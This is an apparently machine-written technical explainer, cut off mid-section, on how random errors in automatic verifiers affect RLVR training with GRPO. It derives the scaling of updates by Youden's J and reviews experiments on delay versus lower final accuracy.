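# Do random errors in the reward only slow reinforcement learning?

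## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training large language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, an automatic checker marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers marked right more likely. Developers use RLVR to improve the reasoning of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network learns from people's preferences how to score answers. RLVR replaces that network with the automatic checker.

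The checkers sometimes mark right answers wrong or wrong answers right, and the model learns from those marks too. Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 are said to show that if these mistakes are random, training takes longer but ends in about the same place. Whether that is true depends on how the algorithm uses the marks and on what "random" and "ends" mean.

### One training step

Most RLVR projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one step of it into four stages:

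1. The model answers the same question several times. Each complete answer is a response, and the responses to one question form a group. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight.
2. A verifier, which is the program or model that does the checking, gives each response a reward: 1 if it accepts the response, 0 if it rejects it.
3. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response lies above or below the rest of its group.
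4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of response *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The update is then

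Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the learning rate, G for the size of the group, and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the model gives response yᵢ to question x. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, so the advantage determines whether each response's term in the update raises or lowers that response's probability, and how strongly. Implementations usually add clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability. Many also add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

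If the verifier is perfect and two of the eight responses in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question in that step.

If the verifier rejects one of the two correct responses, the other correct response gets +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong responses, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. If the verifier instead accepts both correct responses and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, and the update promotes the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. The algorithm cannot distinguish a mistaken reward from a sound one within a single group, so any defence of noisy rewards has to rest on their average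 effect over a great many responses.

### How to measure a verifier's mistakes

A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. The table below gives two examples of each. The answer 12/36 comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the other cases come from Gupta and Joshi. Unit tests are short automatic tests that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one.

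| Task | Response | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer 1/2 | "0.5" | A string-matching checker compares characters and rejects it | False negative |
| Mathematics, answer 1/3 | "12/36" | A rule-based checker does not reduce the fraction and rejects it | False negative |
| Programming | A program with a bug | No unit test covers the faulty case, so every test passes | False positive |
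| Any question | A single colon | A language model acting as judge approves it | False positive |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that the verifier rejects a response, given that the response is correct. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a response, given that the response is wrong. Many published figures use a different denominator. Cai and colleagues, for example, cite an audit in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. This is a share of rejections, so it also depends on how often the model is correct. If a verifier has an FNR of 10% and no false positives, about 9% of its rejections are mistakes when half of the model's responses are correct, and about 47% are mistakes when nine tenths are correct.

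Youden's index, written J, combines the two rates:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts responses at random has J = 0, and so does one that accepts everything, because each accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate. If a verifier accepts 60% of wrong responses and only 50% of correct ones, J is −0.1 and the reward is misleading.

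The index varies widely among real verifiers. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50. But J does not show which kind of error a verifier makes. It is 0.3 both for a verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one, and for a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong responses and never rejects a correct one.

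### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones, and the whole argument depends on this distinction. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the question or the wording of the response. Researchers usually create random errors artificially, by working out the correct reward and then flipping it with a fixed probability. An error is systematic if it depends on a property of the question or the response, as when a verifier accepts any wrong number close to the right one, or any response that contains a certain keyword.

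Under random errors, the FPR and the FNR stay constant as the model changes, because the way a correct or incorrect response is written does not affect its chance of being misjudged. The overall share of mistaken rewards can still change, because it depends on how many responses are correct. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, the verifier misjudges 18% of responses when 20% are correct and 11% when 90% are correct.

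When errors are systematic, the error rates can change during training. Suppose a string-matching checker's only fault is that it rejects decimals. If a model writes 30% of its correct answers as decimals, the false negative rate is 30%. If training shifts the model to fractions, the rate falls to zero without any change to the checker. The false positive rate can rise if a keyword earns the reward, because training can make the keyword more frequent.

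All four errors in the table are systematic. For example, the string-matching checker rejects "0.5" every time. Random error is therefore a simplified model of a verifier. Cai and colleagues call their version "deliberately lightweight". They acknowledge that the errors of real verifiers can depend on content, and they treat their two error rates as effective averages.

The errors must also be independent from one response to the next. Tossing a separate coin for each of eight responses meets this condition, but inverting all eight rewards on a single toss does not, even though the toss doesn't depend on the question or the wording. GRPO learns by comparing responses within a group, so an error shared by the whole group can reverse the comparison, whereas independent errors usually make it noisier.

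### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version of the claim comes from a summary of other people's work by Egashira and colleagues. In their abstract, they write that prior analyses mostly treated errors as random and independent, and concluded that errors "merely slow training with limited effect on final performance". In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that errors "merely delay training progress without changing the final outcome", citing three works. Those works do not agree that the effect is limited, or that there is none.

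Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report that a model tolerated having 40% of its rewards inverted, reaching a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500 against 75.85% with clean rewards. They inverted the rewards question by question, so the errors within a group were not independent. They say that separate flips for each response "can only slow convergence" and have "minimal impact" on final performance. This is almost word for word the claim at issue, but they make it in a remark on their method and report no experiment to support it. They also restrict their conclusion to models that already reason well.

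Cai and colleagues found that noise in the reward hurt their models when left uncorrected. They had to change the update rule to bring scores back close to those of clean training.

Rad and colleagues derived the phrase "rate, not fate" from a mathematical model of GRPO. The model predicts that whenever J is above 0, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. They were more careful about their own training runs, which stopped after 1,410 steps. They "remain agnostic about the exact asymptotic behavior", meaning where the curves would eventually have ended up.

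The strong wording matches an untested remark and a theorem about an idealised algorithm, but not what any of the three groups measured. Egashira and colleagues come closer to the sources in their literature review, where they note that Cai and colleagues found a stronger negative effect. They are challenging the assumption that errors are random, and a rough summary of the earlier work was probably good enough for that purpose. But a reader who stops at the abstract is likely to use the summary as a reference for the harmlessness of random errors, and it is less suitable for that.

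### Two questions inside one claim

"Final performance" can mean the score that training would approach with unlimited time, or the model's score when a real run stops. Noise can lower the second without changing the first.

Suppose that noise halves the speed of learning and does nothing else. With unlimited steps, the noisy run would reach the same final score as the clean run. But a real run has a limited number of steps. After 1,000 steps, say, the noisy run has only got as far as the clean run had after 500. If the clean run had levelled off by step 400, both runs end with the same score. If it was still improving after step 500, the noisy run ends with a lower score, even though the noise only slowed learning.

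The three works examine different outcomes. Rad and colleagues prove a theorem about the limit of unlimited training. Lv and colleagues compare peak scores in runs that had flattened within 150 steps. Cai and colleagues compare models trained under the same settings with and without noise.

Egashira and colleagues describe the possible outcomes in terms of the true reward, which is the score that a perfect verifier would give. In a delay, the true reward runs below that of clean training but eventually reaches a similar value. In a plateau, it rises but settles at a lower value than in clean training. In a collapse, it eventually falls. A delay and a plateau look alike until the curves flatten, because the noisy run is behind in both. A score gap at the end of a short run could therefore reflect either one, so it cannot by itself confirm or refute the claim about unlimited training.

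Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty. A fixed budget cuts the run short, and more steps could make up the difference. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point while the reward pulls it away, and training settles where the two balance. Noise weakens the reward signal and shifts that balance, so it can also change where training ends up, and longer training may not close the gap.

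## Why independent errors leave the average update pointing the right way

The argument for tolerating random errors is that they multiply the average update by J, which leaves its direction unchanged when J is positive. Over many groups, a verifier with a positive J still gives correct responses more reward than wrong ones, and GRPO learns from that difference.

### The average reward

Let r* be the true reward of a response, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the reward that the verifier gives. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability 1 − FNR, so a correct response earns 1 − FNR on average. A wrong response earns FPR on average. One formula covers both cases:

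E[r | r*] = FPR + J · r*

The left side is the average observed reward of a response whose true reward is r*. It equals FPR when r* is 0 and FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR), or 1 − FNR, when r* is 1. So random errors add FPR to the average reward of every response and shrink the extra reward for being correct from 1 to J.

### The policy gradient

Training is meant to raise the average true reward, the share of the model's responses that are correct. The model's way of choosing responses is called its policy, and the policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward fastest.

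The algorithm cannot find this direction by differentiating the verifier, because a pass-or-fail check has no slope. But it can compute how the probability of each response depends on the parameters, so it samples responses, finds the direction that would make each one more likely, and averages these directions using the rewards as weights. With a perfect verifier, only the directions for correct responses contribute, each with full weight.

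Let g be the direction for one response, which is the ∇ log π(y | x) of the update formula. Then

∇E[r*] = E[r* · g]

The average reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward r*. Changing the parameters changes only the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times g. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of r* · g over responses sampled from the model.

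The derivation also needs E[g] = 0. This holds because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so no parameter change can raise all of them at once. If every response earned the same reward, the updates would cancel out on average.

### What the errors do to it

The algorithm has only the observed reward r, so the average direction it follows is E[r · g]. Substituting the formula for the average reward gives

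E[r · g] = E[(FPR + J · r*) · g]

= FPR · E[g] + J · E[r* · g]

= J · ∇E[r*]

The first line replaces the observed reward with its average for a correct or a wrong response. This is valid because, given whether the response is correct, a random error does not depend on the response's wording, and so does not depend on g. The second line separates out the constant, which disappears because E[g] is zero, leaving the clean policy gradient multiplied by J.

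GRPO also removes the constant within each group, by subtracting the group's mean reward. The bonus of FPR raises the average reward of every response equally, so it raises the group mean by the same amount and cancels. For any given set of responses, averaging over the verifier's possible mistakes gives

E[rᵢ − μ] = J · (r*ᵢ − μ*)

where μ is the mean observed reward of the group and μ* its mean true reward.

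Subtracting the mean shrinks the average update slightly, because the mean includes the response's own reward. Cai and colleagues prove that this multiplies the update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight. The same shrinkage occurs with a perfect verifier, so the ratio of the noisy average update to the clean one is still J.

Cai and colleagues also say that training on uncorrected rewards leads to a "biased policy gradient". It is biased in the statistical sense, because its average differs from the clean gradient, but under their assumptions it differs only in length, not direction.

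The constant is harmless only because it multiplies something that averages to zero. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) applies the same formula to a measure of variety among correct responses, which its training method uses to encourage exploration. Under random errors, the measure becomes J times its clean value plus FPR times the variety of all responses. That second term changes with the parameters, so it does not cancel, and false positives reward the model for varying its wrong answers too.

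### An example with eight responses

Suppose that two of the eight responses in a group are correct, and that the verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, so J is 0.7. Cai and colleagues used these error rates and this group size in their main experiments with artificial noise. The advantages below are mean-centred (reward minus group mean) and not divided by the standard deviation.

| | Reward, perfect verifier | Advantage, perfect verifier | Average reward, noisy verifier | Average advantage, noisy verifier |
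|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 correct responses | 1 | +0.75 | 0.8 | +0.525 |
| Each of 6 wrong responses | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.175 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |

Both noisy advantages are exactly 0.7 times the clean ones. The gap between a correct and a wrong response shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which equals J, and it would still be 0.7 if three or five of the eight responses were correct.

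These are averages, and an actual group can look quite different. The verifier marks all eight responses correctly only about 34% of the time.

In this calculation, only the sum of the two error rates matters. With a J of 0.3, the average advantages in the same group are +0.225 and −0.075, whether all the errors are false negatives or all are false positives. If false positives and false negatives affect training differently, the difference must come from something this average leaves out.

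### Where the factor is exact

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the factor is exactly J for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For standard GRPO, they find an additional factor that depends on the model's accuracy.

This additional factor cannot change the direction of the average update for a single question. Every correct response in a group is equally likely to be rejected, and every wrong one is equally likely to be accepted, so on average the division scales all the advantages by the same factor. But a training step usually combines many questions, and because the model is more accurate on some than on others, their updates are scaled by different amounts. The combined update can therefore point in a slightly different direction from the clean one.

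*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a set of experiments with a small model on grade-school math, goes further and argues that the division cancels the weakening exactly. If a verifier flips each reward with probability ε, the average reward is 1 − 2ε times the true reward, plus a constant. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The paper concludes that only the extra randomness from the flips remains.

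Random errors shorten GRPO's average update even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The errors bring the average rewards for correct and incorrect responses closer together, but each reward is still zero or one. Suppose half of the responses in a very large group are correct and the verifier flips 10% of the rewards at random. It still accepts half of the responses, so the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the errors, and the average update is 0.8 times as long as the clean one.

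The paper makes a similar argument about Adam, a common optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. The paper is right that Adam would cancel a uniform shrinking of the gradient. But random errors shrink the average gradient without shrinking the fluctuations around it in proportion, so here too the cancellation is incomplete. As evidence, the paper cites a run with 10% flips that did not lose the 20% the formula seems to predict. But the formula predicts a 20% weaker update, not a 20% lower score.

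Clipping can also break the exact proportion. Rad and colleagues calculate that its effect is negligible when steps are small. Cai and colleagues agree that it rarely matters then, but add that it can change the update's direction when it does take effect. A KL penalty adds a separate term that J does not shrink, so the calculation applies only to the part of the update that comes from the reward, and the full update can point in a different direction.

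### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on six assumptions. Researchers who flip rewards artificially can ensure that the assumptions about the verifier hold, so their experiments mainly test the ones about the algorithm and the data.

1. The error rates depend only on whether the response is correct. This rules out a verifier that rejects decimals or approves a particular phrase. In such cases, Cai and colleagues show, the update contains an extra term that measures how closely the verifier's mistakes track the wording of the response. If the wrong responses that the verifier accepts tend to share a phrase, training promotes the phrase, and taking more samples does not remove that push. The assumption also rules out error rates that differ between questions. El Mansouri and colleagues allow for such differences in their formulas, where each question has its own J. As long as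 every J is positive, the update for each question keeps its direction, but questions that the verifier judges well have more influence on the total.

2. The verifier makes a fresh random draw for each response. This rules out a mistake that repeats, such as a wrong answer key that misjudges responses to the same question every time the question comes up. The errors might average out over many possible answer keys, but the model trains with only one. A single draw for a whole group is less serious if the next group gets a new one. The average mean-centred update is still J times the clean one, because the formula for the average reward applies to each response separately. But it takes more groups for that average to emerge, because one bad draw can reverse a whole group's update.

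3. J is above 0. This rules out verifiers that are uninformative or misleading. At a J of 0 the average update is zero, and below 0 it points away from correct answers. Any positive value preserves the direction, even 0.01, although the update is then only a hundredth of its clean length.

4. The update is linear in the reward, meaning that changing a reward changes the update in proportion. Strictly speaking, this rules out dividing by the group's standard deviation and clipping. Subtracting the group mean is compatible with it.

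5. The model sometimes produces a correct response. This rules out questions that are beyond its reach, where the clean gradient is zero and J times zero is still zero. Rad and colleagues make the same point about their mathematical model, in which training can strengthen a solution that the model already finds occasionally but cannot create one that it never finds. False positives still cause updates on these questions. With an FPR of 0.1, the verifier accepts at least one of eight wrong responses about 57% of the time, and the model then learns from a mistake when a perfect verifier would have left it unchanged. These updates average out to zero, but each one still moves the model.

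6. There are enough samples for the average to show. This rules out conclusions from a few groups, where chance can outweigh the direction that the calculation predicts. Rad and colleagues note that the random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many responses. Even a perfect verifier leaves some of this randomness, because the model samples only a few of its possible responses, and a low J makes the signal smaller in comparison.

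## How a weaker update plays out over a whole training run

With a J of 0.5, the average update is about half as long as it would be with a perfect verifier. Training doesn't necessarily take twice as long, because the length of an update also depends on how often the model is already right, and every update changes that. Rad and colleagues model this feedback over a whole run with a differential equation, and their phrase "rate, not fate" describes its solutions.

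### A model of one question

Rad and colleagues treat each question separately, as a choice between a good way of answering and a bad one. The model picks the bad one with probability p, so its accuracy on the question is 1 − p. They follow only the average update and ignore the luck of individual groups, which is known as a mean-field approximation. Under these simplifications, p changes at the rate

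dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where t counts training steps, η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed reward. The verifier accepts a response with probability q = 1 − FNR − J · p, so σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

The factor J/σ(p) is the average advantage of a good response minus that of a bad one, after GRPO divides both by the standard deviation.

The equation contains the square of p(1 − p) because the product enters twice. The first factor arises because GRPO learns by comparing good responses with bad ones, and there is little to compare when nearly all are good or nearly all are bad. The second is the slope of the S-shaped curve that converts a language model's scores for its options into probabilities. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the same change in score moves a probability of 0.5 much further than a probability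 of 0.01.

With a perfect verifier, σ(p) is √(p(1 − p)), and the equation becomes

dp/dt = −η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The model then learns fastest on questions it gets right half the time. When it gets a question right 90% of the time, p falls at about a fifth of its top speed, and at 99%, p falls at less than a hundredth of its top speed.

In this equation, η is the step size for the scores of a simplified two-way choice, not for the parameters of a real network. The equation therefore gives the relative speed of two runs, but not the number of steps either needs.

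### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive as long as p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J alone determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns to answer the question correctly.
- If J is 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall and only drifts.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns whatever it could do.

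For any positive J, accuracy approaches 100% on every question the model can sometimes solve, unless a KL penalty keeps p above 0.

Real questions have many correct and incorrect solutions, so Rad and colleagues extend the equation to cover them. If J is positive, the correct solution with the highest initial probability gradually replaces the other correct ones, while the remaining probability of a wrong answer spreads evenly over the wrong solutions. The size of J affects only the speed of this process. A noisy run therefore passes through the same states in the same order as a clean one and ends with the same dominant solution, not just the same accuracy.

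This extension assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong solution with the same probability. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a case where that fails. Zhang trained three small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, using the roughly three tests that come with each problem. These tests let some wrong programs through, and they let the same ones through every time. Over 400 steps, the share of responses that were wrong but rewarded fell in one of the three models and stayed flat in the other two. The equation predicts that wrong responses die out. But a wrong program that always passes earns exactly as much as a correct one, so the reward gives no reason for it to disappear, even if J for the question as a whole is positive. (400 steps may also be too few to see a slow decline.)

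The mean-field approximation also leaves out the random fluctuations that come from finite groups. Rad and colleagues compare these to genetic drift, in which a useful gene can vanish from a small population by chance. Their theorem covers only the average path, so it does not guarantee that every question ends up where the average does.

### How long the delay is

In the first version of their paper, Rad and colleagues give a simple rule for the delay: at a J of 0.5, the noisy run needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path. More generally, the delay would be a factor of 1/J. On their project page, Rad and colleagues print a simplified equation from which this rule follows exactly:

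dp/dt = −η · J · p^(3/2)(1 − p)^(3/2)

This is the equation for a perfect verifier, multiplied by J. It leaves out the effect of noise on σ(p), which becomes more important as the model improves.

Suppose the FPR and FNR are both 0.2, so J is 0.6, and the model now gets 1% of its responses wrong. With a perfect verifier, 99% of the rewards are 1 and σ(p) is about 0.10. Dividing by this magnifies the gap between good and bad responses to about 10. Out of 1,000 responses, the noisy verifier rejects 198 of the 990 correct ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so the rewards vary much more. σ(p) is then about 0.40, and the gap is only about 1.5. So the noisy run learns at about 15% of the clean speed at this point, although J is 0.6.

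The late stages of the two runs follow different laws. When p is small and the verifier is perfect, the equation is approximately dp/dt = −η · p^(3/2). The quantity 1/√p then grows at the steady rate η/2, which gives

p ≈ 4 / (η²t²)

If there are any false negatives, σ(p) does not shrink to zero. It approaches σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)), the equation becomes dp/dt = −η · (J/σ₀) · p², and now 1/p is the quantity that grows at a steady rate. The result is

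p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt)

Doubling the length of a clean run cuts the remaining error to a quarter, but doubling a noisy run only halves it. Noise therefore slows training by a factor that grows with the desired accuracy.

Rad and colleagues derive both formulas but do not use them to calculate the delay. Solving each for t and dividing gives a delay factor of σ₀/(2J√p), which is 1/(3√p) when both error rates are 0.2. The noisy run therefore takes about 3.3 times as long as the clean one to reach 1% error and about 10.5 times as long to reach 0.1%. The 1/J rule would give 1.7 in both cases.

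This late slowdown comes from false negatives. If the verifier makes only false positives, σ(p) shrinks to zero as the model improves, and p falls as 4/(η²Jt²). The delay is then 1/√J, or about 1.3 for a J of 0.6, however low the target. False positives slow the start of training instead, because they keep σ(p) large on questions that the model almost never solves, where it would otherwise be small.

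Rad and colleagues revised this part for the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They replaced the fixed rule with a description of noise as changing the speed of a clock by an amount that depends on p. This agrees with the formulas but doesn't limit the delay, because the clock can keep slowing down.

### The effect of group size

The equation uses the standard deviation of the reward over all the responses the model could give. GRPO uses the standard deviation within one group, and the difference is large when the group and p are small. With a perfect verifier and 1% of responses wrong, the equation gives a wrong response an average advantage of about −10. In a group of eight, an advantage can be at most √7, or about 2.65, from zero, and a wrong response reaches this limit when the other seven are correct. About 92% of such groups contain no wrong response and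 produce no update.

So the equation overestimates how fast clean training finishes. It is much more accurate for the noisy run, because a verifier that rejects a fifth of correct responses gives nearly every group a mixture of rewards. Replacing J/σ(p) with the exact average gap for groups of eight gives a much smaller estimated delay. The table compares the two calculations for an FPR and an FNR of 0.2, starting from 50% error. Neither calculation appears in the paper.

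| Error to be reached | Delay factor, original equation | Delay factor, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 10.8 | 2.1 |

(The first column differs a little from 3.3 and 10.5 because it covers the whole run, not just the late stage.)

In groups of eight, even the error in the clean run eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, and the delay levels off at about 2.1. In groups of 64 it would level off at about 5.4, because larger groups allow larger advantages, so the clean run benefits more from the division. The delay is still greater than 1/J, but it is moderate for these error rates and the group size that Rad and colleagues used in their experiment. Their late-stage formulas apply to groups large enough to contain several wrong responses even when wrong responses are rare.

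### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 others for validation. They flipped the rewards from the unit tests at random, with one probability for correct programs and another for wrong ones.

They trained with GRPO and no KL penalty for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They ran each setting five times and scored the trained models with the unflipped tests. Accuracy in the table is the share of validation problems the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over the runs. Accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

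| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results support the rule about the sign of J. Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive J, hardly changed when J was 0, and collapsed when J was just below 0. The small change at 0 fits the equation, but Zhang notes that random rewards have produced large gains elsewhere.

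The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. For a question that the model solves 13% of the time, a J of −0.1 should move p more than ten times as slowly as a perfect verifier. Yet the model lost 12.6 points in the time clean training took to gain 8. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. A deteriorating model may write longer responses, and the training software gives zero reward to any response over the length limit. This adds false negatives and pushes J down further. If they are right, the error rates changed during training even though the researchers had fixed the probability of a flip.

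The experiment offers much less support for the claim that all runs with a positive J end in the same place. The run with J = 0.7 finished 2.2 points behind the clean run, and the two runs with J = 0.3 finished 4.8 and 6.2 points behind. Rad and colleagues link the difference between those two to their late-stage formulas, but the formulas predict the opposite order. The noisy runs achieved about 73%, 40% and 23% of the clean run's gain, roughly in line with J. These gaps could arise because the noisy runs were only delayed or because they levelled off at different scores.

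The runs were also far from the limit the theorem describes. In theory, accuracy goes to 100% on every training question the model can sometimes solve, but the clean run ended at 20.8% on the validation problems. Part of this gap is unrelated to the length of training, because the equation treats each question separately and doesn't cover problems outside the training set. Still, the gap means the experiment observed an early part of the curve, where a difference in speed matters most, so Rad and colleagues were right to leave the limit open.

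### Runs that came closer to levelling off

In an experiment added in the conference version, Rad and colleagues trained DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well a response is going and assigns credit to individual words or word fragments. After two passes through the data, the runs with a positive J had risen from about 24% to nearly the same score, between 63% and 64%. Runs with a J near 0 stayed at 21–22%, and runs with a negative J fell to 1–3%.

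This fits "rate, not fate" better than the coding results do. It also shows that the sign rule holds for algorithms other than GRPO and tasks other than programming. It is stronger evidence for equal endpoints if the positive values of J were well below 1, since an almost perfect verifier should give almost the clean score under any theory.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) provide an independent comparison on MBPP in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Their reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. In one setting, they picked 10% of responses at random and inverted all their test results. They started from Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 on the validation problems. After 259 steps, the average score was 0.884 over four clean runs and 0.863 over two noisy runs, so the noisy runs achieved about 95% of the clean gain.

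Plesner and colleagues say their results fit the prediction that noise mainly affects speed, but note that they trained for a limited number of steps. The clean runs reached their best score at step 209 on average, so they had little left to gain by the end. The noisy runs finished about two points behind, and they may have been still catching up or have levelled off slightly lower. The gap could also be chance, since separate runs with the same settings differed by about one point.

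They also trained a second model, GLM4 9B, and its results are harder to explain as a delay. With the same noise it ended at 0.835, compared with 0.884 for clean training. The noisy run peaked at 0.866 at step 59, whereas the clean runs peaked at 0.905 at step 159 on average. If noise only slowed training, the noisy run should have peaked later and at about the same score. But this was a single noisy run, and the score on 90 validation problems fluctuates during training, so the early peak may have been due to chance.

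## When a delay becomes a lower final score

A noisy run with a positive J eventually catches up with a clean one if its random errors average out, it has enough updates left, and only the reward influences how the model changes. Many real runs don't meet all three conditions, so noise can lower their final score as well as slow them down.

### Updates that cancel only on average

When the model cannot solve a question, false positives cause updates that a perfect verifier would not. With an FPR of 0.1 and groups of eight, about two thirds of these updates come from groups in which the verifier accepts exactly one wrong response. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies rewards that are rare in their group, so that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct response would get.

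If a single coin toss instead inverted the rewards for the whole group, all eight responses would earn the same reward and the model would not change. This may partly explain why Plesner and colleagues found separate flips for each response more harmful than flips shared by a group.

The updates from false positives cancel on average because the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. But on hard questions, this averaging takes a long time. Suppose the model solves a question 2% of the time, and the verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and no false negatives. Out of 1,000 responses, the verifier accepts all 20 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so more than four fifths of the rewards go to wrong answers. The average update still points in the right direction because a correct response is ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

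Random updates can also do lasting damage, through the genetic drift that Rad and colleagues describe. In their model, a solution whose probability has reached zero never comes back, so bad luck early in training can permanently remove a rare correct solution. In a real language model the probability never reaches exactly zero, but a solution that turns up once in a million responses will hardly ever earn a reward, so more training steps do not bring it back. Training without reward errors can lose solutions this way too, but false positives make it more likely, because they keep causing updates on questions where a perfect verifier would usually cause none.

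### Two estimates of the cost

In the averaged model, noise slows training by roughly 1/J, at least early on. Older results on learning from noisy data contain 1/J² instead.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that has to find the correct yes-or-no rule among N candidates. It sees labelled examples, and each label is wrong with probability f, below one half. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

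If errors flip a share f of the labels at random, the correct rule differs from the labels in a share f of cases. A rule that is wrong in a share ε of cases differs from them in a share f + ε(1 − 2f). The errors therefore shrink the gap between the two rules from ε to ε(1 − 2f). For a verifier whose FPR and FNR both equal f, 1 − 2f is J.

The random fluctuation in an observed share shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the gap means that the learner needs four times as many. The argument of Angluin and Laird leads to a sufficient number of

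m = 2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2f))²

where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. Raising f from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts J from 0.6 to 0.2 and makes m nine times as large.

The same square appears in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) replaces each observed reward with a rescaled one that equals the true reward on average. It proves that a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, then needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. The square arises because the rescaling divides by J, which restores the average but also magnifies the fluctuations, so the bound on their variance grows with 1/J².

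Both results are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so a learner may need fewer. Neither covers GRPO on uncorrected rewards, so they do not show that a noisy GRPO run must use 1/J² times as many samples as a clean one.

A rough calculation reconciles the two estimates. Each GRPO step moves the model by an average amount proportional to J, and by a random amount whose size depends much less on J. After 1/J times as many steps as in the clean run, the average movements add up to the same distance, but the accumulated random movement is larger by a factor of 1/√J because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. Sampling 1/J times as many responses per step as well removes this excess, which brings the total number of responses to 1/J² times that of the clean run.

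At a J of 0.5, the noisy run then needs twice as many steps and four times as many responses. At a J of 0.1, it needs ten times as many steps and a hundred times as many responses. A researcher who adds only the extra steps gets the same average progress but more random movement. How much that movement lowers the score depends on the model and the task.

### A fixed budget with a falling learning rate

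If a run stops before a delayed model has caught up, the delay lowers its final score. Reducing the learning rate during training, as many runs do, makes this worse. A common choice is the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate from a peak to zero along half a cosine wave.

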